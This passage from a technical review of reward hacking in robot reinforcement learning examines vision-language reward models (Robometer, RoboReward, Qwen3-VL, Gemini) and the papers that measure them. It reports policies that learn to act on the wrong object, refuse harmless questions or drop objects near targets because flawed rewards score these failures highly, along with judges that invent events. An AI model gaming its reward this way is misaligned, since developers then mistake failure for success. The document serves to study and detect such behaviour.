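| Wrong object scores .60: wrong object | 10% | 18.7% | 36.9% | 4.7% |
| Wrong object scores .70: success | 10% | 19.8% | 37.9% | 4.7% |
| Wrong object scores .70: wrong object | 10% | 21.9% | 56.5% | 95.3% |

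When the wrong object scores .70, the success rate rises to about 38% and then collapses. Success scores .65, so it becomes more frequent only while the average score is below .65, which holds until about $1/\beta = 8$. After that, the wrong object increasingly replaces it. This is the usual pattern in reward hacking, where the true outcome improves for a while and then gets worse as the score keeps rising.

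When the wrong object scores .60, the success rate never falls. The wrong-object share peaks at about 37% and then declines, so sufficiently strong optimization would remove most of these failures. But a developer who stopped at $1/\beta = 8$ would have a policy that succeeds more than five times as often as before and also acts on the wrong object nearly four times as often. At $1/\beta = 2$, the success rates in the two versions differ by less than one percentage point, so a developer who tracked only success could not tell which version was under way.

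Real scores vary within an outcome, and this variation matters more as optimization gets stronger because the formula exponentiates the scores. Suppose wrong-object failures still average .60, but one in ten scores .96, perhaps because of a favourable camera angle, and the rest score .56. At $1/\beta = 20$, wrong-object failures make up 98% of attempts, compared with 27% if every such failure scores .60. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about language models, where rare answers with very high scores can reverse the direction that the averages predict.

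### Why accuracy on a test set hides the problem

Developers often summarise a reward model's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In the first version of the example, every success outscores every failure, so the AUROC is 1.0. Wrong-object failures still nearly double, because growth depends on how far each score is from the average, while the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In the second version, every wrong-object failure outscores every success, and the AUROC is still 0.89.

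Luo and colleagues show where that number comes from. The overall AUROC is an average of two narrower ones, weighted by the number of failures in each comparison:

$$A = \frac{n_W\,A_{S,W} + n_N\,A_{S,N}}{n_W + n_N}$$

Here $A_{S,W}$ is the AUROC for successes against the $n_W$ wrong-object failures, and $A_{S,N}$ is the AUROC for successes against the $n_N$ other failures. In the example, one failure in nine is a wrong-object failure, so $A_{S,W}$ has a weight of only 1/9. A more realistic reward model might have an AUROC of .50, which is chance, against wrong-object failures and .95 against the others. Its overall AUROC would be $.50/9 + .95 \times 8/9 = .90$, which is high even though the model can't tell the right object from the wrong one.

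On the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task, Robometer's AUROC was .914 against other failures but .539 against wrong-object failures. Its overall AUROC was still .850 because wrong-object failures made up only 17% of the failures. Developers therefore need the AUROC against wrong-object failures, $A_{S,W}$, reported separately. They also need the mean scores, since even a high $A_{S,W}$ does not rule out growth in wrong-object failures.

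Ranking accuracy, the usual measure for preference models, has a similar weakness. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that it counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. Errors usually do little damage if the output scores below the policy's average anyway, or if the policy almost never produces it. The researchers built versions of the measure that account for this, and these typically predicted a language model's performance after training better than plain accuracy did. The correlation could still be weak, so it remains necessary to check what the trained policy does.

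### Where the formula breaks down

The formula multiplies old probabilities, so an outcome that the starting policy never produces stays at zero, and a very rare one stays rare for a long time. If only one attempt in 10,000 had ended on the wrong object, with a score of .70, that outcome's share at $1/\beta = 8$ would be about 0.13% instead of 56.5%.

A theorem in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on long reasoning tasks, puts a limit on this effect for rewards that arrive only at the end of an attempt. If the starting policy earns a reward above zero with probability $p$, and the largest possible reward is $R_{\max}$, then no outcome's probability can change by more than

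$$(e^{R_{\max}/\beta}-1)\,p$$

With $R_{\max}=1$, $p = .001$ and $1/\beta = 2$, the limit is about 0.6 percentage points. At $1/\beta = 8$ it exceeds 100 percentage points and is no longer informative. The theorem matters mainly for strict success-or-failure rewards, because a vision-language model's score is rarely exactly zero.

The formula also describes the best possible policy for the objective, and real training may take a long time to get there. Shang and colleagues studied policy gradient, the family of algorithms that most of this training uses. In their simplest case, an output's logit (the number that a softmax turns into its probability) changes at the rate

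$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big)$$

Training raises an output's logit when its score is above average, at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its margin above the average. Suppose 20% of attempts involve the wrong object, 2% succeed and 78% make no progress, with scores of .60, .65 and .15 respectively. The average score is .25, so the wrong object's logit grows at a rate of $.20 \times .35 = .070$ and success's at $.02 \times .40 = .008$. The wrong object's logit initially grows almost nine times as fast, even though success has the higher score.

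Shang and colleagues proved that rewarding mediocre outputs can keep a policy near them for an arbitrarily long time. A scoring error that rates a mediocre output too low can therefore speed up learning, and partial credit can hurt if the starting policy produces partly correct outputs much more often than fully correct ones. This is a concern for progress-based robot rewards, because reaching for the wrong object can look a lot like progress.

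When outputs share features in the network, training that makes one more likely also makes the others more likely. A policy that uses similar movements to open two drawers might open both more often even if only one is rewarded. This is another reason to compare the results with those from training on a ground-truth reward.

Training can also produce behaviour that was absent from the starting policy's attempts. In eight drawer runs by Luo and colleagues, wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 percentage points. Reweighting the starting attempts had predicted a rise of 7.2 points. The prediction had the right direction and roughly the right size, which is reasonable for a formula that ignores how neural networks learn.

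### How this fits the theory of overoptimization

The reward in the first version of the example is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because a policy that always acts on the wrong object would never succeed but would earn .60, compared with .245 for the starting policy. The reweighted policy never moves toward that policy, however, because its success rate grows at every strength of optimization.

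Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall directly in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and they called its output the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimized policies against those. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed

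$$R(d) = d(a - bd) \quad\text{and}\quad R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$$

The first curve is for picking the best of $n$ samples, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately in each case. The researchers chose the first curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

They also explain why ordinary noise is not enough to produce the fall. If the learned reward equals the true reward $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $E$, then a higher score still means a higher true reward on average. Each extra point of score just brings a smaller gain,

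$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

of a point. A decline requires something else, such as rare extreme errors or a systematic error like scoring the wrong drawer at .70 every time. And because these curves track only an average, a run in which success and wrong-object failures rise together could look perfectly healthy on them.

More training data for the reward model helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of at most $K$:

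$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $q$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit. With $q = 1$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit by only 8%. In experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, a law of this form explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

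Their model treats the true reward of each response as an independent random draw, so errors in its reward models come from having too few comparisons or comparisons that are too noisy. Errors in attribute binding are harder to correct, because adding comparisons helps little if hardly any of them test binding.

Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that a learned reward can have low prediction error and still lead to high regret, the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best possible one. The average error depends on which outcomes are in the data. If wrong-object attempts make up one in a thousand outcomes, a reward model can score every such attempt far too highly and still have a tiny average error. A policy that learns to make these attempts will get the inflated score every time.

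### Failures that earn more after training

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues tried to measure how much of a rise in reward comes from failures. Their policy was itself a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, which answered questions about pictures. Some questions were harmless and others risky, so the policy had to decide whether to answer or refuse. Simple rules determined the rewards for these questions, and a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the answers after training. It labelled an answer as hacking if, for example, the policy refused a harmless question or gave a generic reply that ignored the picture.

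Their measure is the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{after}}) > r(y_{\text{before}})\big)$$

The NRFR is the share of new answers that are hacking, counting only questions where the reward rose during reinforcement learning. Suppose 30 of 100 new answers are hacking, including 16 of the 40 whose reward rose. The overall rate is 30% but the NRFR is 40%, so hacking is more common among the answers that gained reward. Yao and colleagues found this pattern with two different rewards, in both the smallest and the largest model.

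They conclude that training creates failures. The NRFR alone doesn't establish that, because it would also count a bad answer that replaced a slightly lower-scoring bad answer.

The simplest reward depended only on whether the model refused. The model gained 3 points for refusing a risky question and lost 3 for answering it. On harmless questions, it gained 1.5 for answering and lost 1.5 for refusing. The training set had 415 harmless questions and 234 risky ones. Before small adjustments for length and repetition, a model that refused everything would average about +0.12 points and one that answered everything about −0.12, so a policy that ignored the pictures and the questions would do better by always refusing.

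The table gives the share of answers that the judge labelled as hacking, by the size of the policy in billions of parameters.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With keywords for the picture's contents too | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less, but a better reward helped at every size. With the refusal-only reward, the judge still scored 54.9% of the largest model's answers below those the model gave before reinforcement learning. With reference keywords, the largest model improved on average, but 26.4% of its answers got worse.

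This study increased the policy's size but kept the reward as a fixed set of rules, so it doesn't show that bigger models solve the problem, or what a bigger reward model would do. The failures it found were also mostly needless refusals, which have little to do with relations or binding. Other evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL distance, while Luo and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively.

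The choice of algorithm also affected the hacking rate. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and took away a point for most other answers. Hacking rates were 48–53% with the GRPO algorithm and 67–68% with RLOO. The reweighting formula has a single optimum for a given reward, starting policy and $\beta$, so the gap probably reflects how far, and along what path, each algorithm had moved the policy.

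Adding visual checks to a reward can increase hacking. In the bottom row of the table, rewarding answers for naming things in the picture made hacking more common at every size, because a model can list objects without using them to answer the question. On a separate set of questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a judgement by Qwen3-VL-235B, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. But they also used Qwen3-VL-235B as their judge, so some of the improvement may come from the policy learning to write answers that this model rates well.

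## False positives in robot learning

The first experiments with vision-language rewards showed little sign of reward hacking. When Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid in 2023, higher CLIP scores generally meant better poses. They linked the failures they saw to known limits of CLIP, such as weak spatial reasoning. That year, Baumli and colleagues saw their CLIP reward and the true reward rise together until training ended.

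Errors in relations or attribute binding had little chance to affect either set of tasks. The humanoid was alone in the scene and the instruction named one body and one pose, so there was no other figure to confuse it with and no colour to assign to the wrong object. Baumli and colleagues' reward only had to distinguish the instruction from a list of other tasks, which a scorer can usually do by recognising objects.

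Their runs also stopped while both curves were still rising, so true reward might have fallen with more training, as it typically does in reward hacking.

### Similarity rewards in longer tasks

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found problems when tasks had many steps. The researchers trained agents in three games: the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the grid world Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Rewards in these games are rare, so they wrote a walkthrough for each game and gave the agent extra reward when its behaviour resembled the current instruction. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, using CLIP and a video version called X-CLIP, both fine-tuned on expert play.

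They describe two faults in such rewards. In the first, which they call "state entanglement", the score depends on the wording of the instruction and not on what the actions did to the world. For example, "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words but lead to very different states. To test for this fault, they reversed videos of successful play or put "do not" in front of the instruction.

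The other fault is composition insensitivity. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn the reward for only picking up the tool. An agent told to switch off a machine and then service it may earn the reward even if it services the machine first. To test this, the researchers joined two clips and their two instructions, then swapped the order of the clips or the instructions, or removed one of them. The mismatched pairs still got high scores.

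Only some of these tests strictly concern composition. Reversing a video or putting two clips in the wrong order changes only how the parts relate in time, so the result forms a minimal pair with the original. Shortening a video removes part of it, and inserting "do not" adds words to the instruction. None of the tests swaps properties between objects, so they don't test attribute binding.

The table shows the agents' scores, where higher is better. Pixl2R is a language reward based only on the current frame, and ELLM- is one based on how the scene has changed. The novelty reward, DEIR, doesn't use language and rewards the agent for seeing new things. BiMI is the correction that Huang and colleagues propose.

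| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

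Without the correction, both language rewards did worse than no added reward in every game, although ELLM- nearly matched it in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers mapped where agents received rewards and found them spread over large areas instead of concentrated at the goals. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. They also favoured easy actions, such as moving in the direction the instruction mentioned, over ones that needed good timing. This is reward hacking, but the behaviour was mostly unfinished or irrelevant. Only the insensitivity to order clearly concerns a relation.

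Existing systems of this kind also treat an instruction as complete once its accumulated reward passes a preset threshold, so small false positives can add up and move the agent on to the next instruction before it has done anything useful.

### Whether false positives do more harm than missed successes

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding a failure does more damage than failing to reward a success. Their theoretical argument treats the added reward as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. Leaving out the discount weights, the harm from a poor estimate has an upper bound that depends on the sum

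$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable future reward and $\tilde V^*$ is the same quantity in the game with the added reward. The left-hand term grows when $h$ is too low in states that the best policy $\pi^*$ visits. The right-hand term grows when $h$ is too high in states that the trained policy $\pi$ visits. If $h$ is pessimistic enough everywhere, the right-hand term can't be positive, and a single false positive can break that guarantee. The intuition is that a policy chooses which states it visits, so it can keep returning to those that the reward overrates.

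This doesn't prove that false positives are worse. A higher upper bound doesn't mean the policy performs worse, and missed successes also raise the bound, through the left-hand term.

In another experiment, the researchers started with a perfect reward for reaching each subgoal. In one version they removed a percentage of these rewards. In another they kept them all and added a small one-off bonus of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false bonuses hurt performance more. However, a map has far more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage probably produced many more false positives than missed successes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their long tasks with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help an agent explore.

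Their correction makes the reward harder to earn. With $s(x,c)$ as the similarity between behaviour $x$ and instruction $c$, the BiMI reward is

$$r(x,c) = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[s(x,c)\ge q] - \rho(c),\ 0\big)$$

The agent earns a reward only if the similarity reaches a threshold $q$, and only once for each instruction. The researchers set $q$ so that a chosen share of examples of correct behaviour pass. For instruction $c$, $\rho(c)$ is the fraction of time steps in the previous round of training at which the similarity passed the threshold. If "climb the ladder" passed 90% of the time, its reward falls to 0.1, because matches that frequent are probably false alarms.

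BiMI roughly tripled Pixl2R's score in Minigrid but lowered both language rewards' scores in Crafter. Compared with using novelty alone, adding a BiMI reward helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, made almost no difference in Minigrid and did considerable harm in Crafter. BiMI also can't correct a reward model's insensitivity to composition. If two steps in the wrong order score as high as the same steps in the right order, both orders pass the threshold and earn the same reward.

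### Success declared too early

Generative models handle composition better than CLIP, but policies can exploit their errors too. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL to classify videos of a robot's attempts as successes or failures. In one task, a simulated arm had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task in any of five runs. The model often labeled an attempt a success when the arm had only picked up the nut.

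A judge that detects a nut, a gripper and a peg without checking whether the nut is on the peg would make this mistake, but so would one that is generally too lenient with unfinished attempts. Comparing the judge's verdicts on a nut resting on the peg and the same nut resting beside it could separate the two explanations. The result is clearly reward hacking, but a missing relation is only one possible cause.

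Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training begins and leaves the model unchanged. It works as follows:

1. A person or a scripted controller supplies a few successful demonstrations. The simulated tasks used three each.
2. The researchers cut every demonstration at every time step. This produces many clips that stop before success and some that include it.
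3. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction.
4. The new instruction replaces the old one if it improves the judge's verdicts on the clips.

After 100 rounds, the researchers start again from scratch, and they keep the best instruction from ten such runs. The measure of improvement for an instruction $p$ is

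$$O(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p)$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of successful clips that it accepts. A perfect instruction scores 1.01, but an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00. The search can easily get stuck at that useless solution, which is why the researchers repeat it.

On a can-moving task, the judge accepted 26.1% of unfinished clips and all successful ones when given the original instruction. The tuned instruction cut false positives to zero, but the judge accepted only 68.8% of successful clips. Policies still learned better with the tuned instruction. Across four tasks in the MetaWorld simulator, tuning raised success rates by up to 40%. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, tuning led to a 20% higher success rate after about 100 attempts, roughly matching the result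 with the researchers' hand-defined success check.

The false-positive rate of zero was measured on the same clips that guided the search, so the rate on new attempts could be higher. More importantly for composition, the robot handles the right object in every demonstration, so the failures in the tuning data are all unfinished attempts, with no finished attempts on the wrong object. Some tuned instructions added helpful detail, such as describing the nut as "a gray circular object". But one described a blue stick as red, because the model judged the clips more accurately with that wording. If the scene had also contained a red stick, the instruction would have named the wrong object.

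### Rewards that change with the wording

Demo2Reward works because the judge's verdict depends on the task's wording, but that sensitivity is also a weakness. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity using 2,390 videos of real robots with known progress scores and 21,673 verified paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per video. The paraphrases changed individual words, changed the sentence structure, or switched between describing an action and describing its goal.

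Rewording the instruction could change the verdict on the same video from failure to success. The problem was widespread among proprietary and open models, and it got worse as paraphrases moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

Sensitivity to paraphrase is almost the opposite of a compositional blind spot. Scores should stay the same across paraphrases, which share a meaning, but differ within a minimal pair, where the meanings differ. A bag-of-words reward would pass any paraphrase that only reordered the words and fail every minimal pair, so a stable score is no evidence that a model checks relations or binding.

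A policy can't exploit this weakness directly, because the developer chooses the instruction. But an unlucky phrasing may still determine which failures earn a high reward, and the policy can exploit those failures. Jeung and colleagues found that dedicated reward models, trained on robot videos with progress labels, were much more stable than general models. RoboReward and Robometer are dedicated reward models.

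### RoboReward and the supply of wrong instructions

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A reward model that saw only these could learn to give every video full marks. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues created failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene and the robot's actions.
2. It plans new instructions for which the same video would deserve a score of 1, 2, 3 or 4.
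3. A smaller language model writes one command for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the results against the scoring rubric and rejects any that don't fit.

For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. The researchers also cut successful videos short to produce unfinished attempts. They added human-scored attempts from RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies in many real settings, for a total of 45,072 training examples.

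The relabelling covers some errors of composition. Commands scored 3 or 4 must keep the original object but can change where it should end up. Commands scored 1 can name an object that the robot never touched. These commands are closer to minimal pairs than randomly chosen instructions are, because the scene stays the same.

However, the final check may discard many of the wrong-object examples. Its prompt instructs GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the main object in the instruction doesn't match the object in the video. Taken literally, this rule would remove a video of a robot moving a pepper when the instruction names a banana lying next to it. The same prompt lists handling the wrong object as a reason for a score of 1 in one place and as an example of a score of 3 in another. These inconsistent rules could easily leave the training data with too few clear examples of wrong-object failures.

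Lee and colleagues then tested 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose scores people had checked. They measured the average distance between the predicted and correct scores on the five-point scale. The larger version of RoboReward, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error at 0.665, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. The newest models tested date from December 2025, so the ranking doesn't show which models are best now.

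An average error like this one can stay low even when a model consistently misjudges a rare kind of failure. If one test episode in a hundred showed a robot acting on the wrong object, scoring all of these episodes 5 instead of 1 would raise the average error by only 0.04.

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of .83 between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, so accuracy explained about 69% of the variation in performance. They used versions of one reward model from different stages of its training, and tested them on three simulated tasks: lifting an object, moving a can and fitting a square nut. The correlation shows that generally better reward models help, but it doesn't show that low average error prevents wrong-object failures, because these tasks gave the robot no similar object to pick up by mistake.

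The researchers also trained a real arm on two tasks and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

Lee and colleagues describe videos in which Gemini gave failed attempts 5 out of 5. In one, the gripper slipped to the side and the drawer stayed shut. When the researchers asked Gemini for a description, its description had the gripper closing on the handle and pulling. Gemini invented this event but did not confuse one object with another. In another video, the robot held the monkey above the towel without putting it down. Giving this attempt full marks was an error about a relation, since the instruction required the monkey to be on top of the towel.

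### Robometer and comparisons between videos

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on more than a million videos of people and 21 types of robot. Many of the videos show failed attempts. Judging how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment is hard, but judging that a success was better is easy. Robometer therefore learns partly by predicting which of two videos better fulfils the same instruction.

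Some comparisons pair a success with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task. Others take one video and rewind part of it, so that the robot appears to undo its progress. Still others pair videos of two different tasks and use the instruction from one of them. The video that doesn't match the instruction counts as the worse of the two, and its correct progress score is zero throughout, however well the robot performed.

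Pairing videos from different tasks teaches the model to use the instruction. But, as in CLIP's training batches, the alternatives usually mention different objects, so a model can often choose correctly by recognising the objects alone. Liang and colleagues made this somewhat harder by taking half of these pairs from the same dataset, so that the background is less of a clue. They also included a dataset in which scenes contain similar objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray. Still, "the red bowl on the blue plate" would be paired with "the blue bowl on the red plate" only by chance.

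On videos from new settings, Robometer chose correctly in 97.6% of comparisons between different tasks, but in only 82.5% of comparisons between better and worse attempts. GPT-5 mini, which saw only the final frame of each video, scored 65.1% and 55.5%, respectively. The 97.6% figure does not measure performance on minimal pairs.

Liang and colleagues also removed each type of comparison in turn and measured the effect with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when a model ranks every pair of attempts correctly and −1 when it ranks every pair backwards. The full model scored .643, compared with .560 without the pairs from different tasks and .480 without the rewound videos. Learning to notice undone progress therefore improved $\tau$ more than learning to notice the wrong task did, but $\tau$ only compares attempts at the same task.

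### A bowl, a pot and a dish rack

Liang and colleagues compared the two reward models on a real robot arm. They used the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, which is the same size as Robometer. The arm started with $\pi_0$, an existing general-purpose policy, and reinforcement learning adjusted the random noise that $\pi_0$ turns into movements. Each reward model's output also determined when an attempt counted as a success, so a false positive both rewarded the attempt and ended it early.

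In the single-stage task, the robot had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. In the two-stage task, it had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Each training run took about 40 minutes of robot time.

| | Before training | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Corn in the pot, then lid | 20% | 20% | 70% |

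During training on the bowl task, RoboReward signalled success 51 times, and 45 of those signals were false positives. All 18 of Robometer's success signals were correct. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot had moved another object instead of the bowl. This is an error of composition, because the bowl, the table and the requested action were all present, but the robot had applied the action to the wrong object.

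Even so, the policy trained with RoboReward improved from 20% to 55%. Correct rewards and partial credit for real progress apparently outweighed many of the false positives. Liang and colleagues do not give the rate of wrong-object failures before and after training, so the result shows a faulty reward and a less successful policy, but not that the policy learned to choose the wrong object more often.

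The two-stage task comes closer to showing learned behaviour. The original policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave these attempts full marks, which moved the robot on to the next stage. Liang and colleagues had set a penalty of 2 points per step in the first stage and 1 point in the second to encourage progress between stages, so a false success also reduced the penalty. After training, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

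Here the reward model confused "in the pot" with "near the pot", a failure to check a relation. But the original policy already missed the pot when placing the corn. Without a count of misses before and after training, it's unclear whether training made them more common or merely failed to correct them.

Each policy had only 20 test attempts, so 85% and 55% correspond to 17 and 11 successes, a gap that could plausibly arise by chance. The gap in the two-stage task, 14 successes against 4, is much harder to explain by chance. Robometer also differed from RoboReward in its amount of data, training method and rule for declaring success, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered most.

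Robometer's zero false positives applied only to that run. In another test, Liang and colleagues used 100 videos from seven tasks, 70 of which showed failures, and flagged an attempt as a failure when the model's predicted progress stalled or fell. Averaged over the tasks, Robometer missed 23% of failures and RoboReward missed 31%. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, Robometer also scored attempts on the wrong drawer almost as high as successes.

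### Which failures a reward model needs to see

Liang and colleagues credit a 2026 position paper by Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, with showing that even a few failed attempts in the prompt can bring a model's rewards closer to those that people specify. Such examples are useful because a policy in training produces many failures, and a reward model given only expert demonstrations has no examples of how to score them.

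Liang and colleagues' own experiments support the general claim. They trained one version of Robometer only to predict progress on successful videos, a second to also compare those videos with each other, and a third with failed attempts added. Across the three versions, Kendall's $\tau$ on videos from new settings rose from .31 to .54 to .64. The average gap between the final scores of successes and failures grew from .08 to .24 to .32. In two simulated tasks, policies also learned fastest with the version trained on failures.

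RoboReward's results show that the source of the failures in the training data matters too. When Lee and colleagues left out the altered instructions and shortened videos, the 4-billion-parameter model's error on the full benchmark rose from .845 to 1.450. The training data still contained thousands of real attempts from RoboArena, including many failures, and the error on RoboArena's own videos barely changed. Those failures all came from one type of robot, and the model evidently learned little from them about how other robots fail.

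The same reasoning applies to composition. For one of their simulated datasets, Liang and colleagues produced failures by adding random noise to the movements in successful demonstrations. A robot with shaky movements will mostly miss or drop the right object, and will rarely complete the task with the wrong one. A reward model can therefore learn to recognise clumsy failures very well while training on few examples of skilful attempts on the wrong object.

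Liang and colleagues show one video in which the robot smoothly grasped the wrong object and Robometer's progress score stayed low. They also warn that Robometer may misjudge rare or subtle failures that differ from most of its training data. Such failures may become more common as a policy improves, because a robot must be fairly competent to complete the whole task with the wrong object. Weak policies will produce few of these failures, so developers would need to stage them or keep collecting new ones as training proceeds.

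## A robot that learns to act on the wrong object

Luo and colleagues built two tasks for *CriticHack* whose scenes include a wrong object that the robot could use instead of the right one. They trained policies on several rewards and counted how often each policy acted on the wrong object before and after training. Their drawer experiment meets all three conditions for showing that a policy has exploited a compositional blind spot: the reward fails on a minimal pair, the wrongly composed outcome becomes more frequent, and an independent measurement confirms the increase.

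### The two tasks

In the drawer task, a simulated arm is told to "open the middle drawer" of a three-drawer cabinet. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. The upper drawer starts partly open and serves as the distractor. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further out than it started.

In the stacking task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube nearby is either blue or a red very similar to the target's. A wrong-object failure occurs when the arm makes a stable stack with the decoy.

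The policies are diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a short sequence of movements. Each policy first learned from demonstrations. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusted all 252 million parameters of the refining network over 5,040 attempts per training run. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues used two starting policies. One had learned only from demonstrations, and the other had already trained on RoboReward and Robometer. The demonstration-only policy gives the cleaner test, and the drawer results below are for that policy unless noted otherwise.

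Robometer received the instruction and eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was its success probability at the last frame. RoboReward-8B scored the same frames on its scale of 1 to 5. The ground-truth reward was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as a fraction of 54 mm. The researchers used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts for every reward, so differences in the results come from the reward. They classified the outcomes from the simulator's record.

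They also ran constrained experiments in which they froze the policy and trained only a small selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to refine. This limits what the robot can learn but makes the effect of optimization easier to calculate.

### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

Before reinforcement learning, the drawer policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column counts every attempt that pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm, including successful ones. The "Robometer recipe" is the Robometer developers' published training procedure, which also uses the model's progress estimates.

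| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer pulled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The five Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures by between 9.2 and 13.5 points. The five ground-truth runs changed them by between −0.4 and +4.1 points, so the two groups don't overlap. Luo and colleagues then added three runs per reward. Across all eight runs per reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the ground truth. If the choice of reward made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur about twice in 10,000 tries.

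The success rate also makes Robometer look better than it is. The rate rose by 10.0 points over the eight runs, but in about half of the extra successes the robot had also pulled out the upper drawer. Successes in which the robot left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the ground-truth reward.

The effect was smaller with the starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Robometer raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while a ground-truth reward lowered them by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. Here the researchers matched each test attempt before training with the same test after training. Across five Robometer runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. So the robot rarely switched from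 the right drawer to the wrong one. It became better at opening drawers in general, as the reweighting formula predicts when successes and wrong-object failures both score well above the average attempt.

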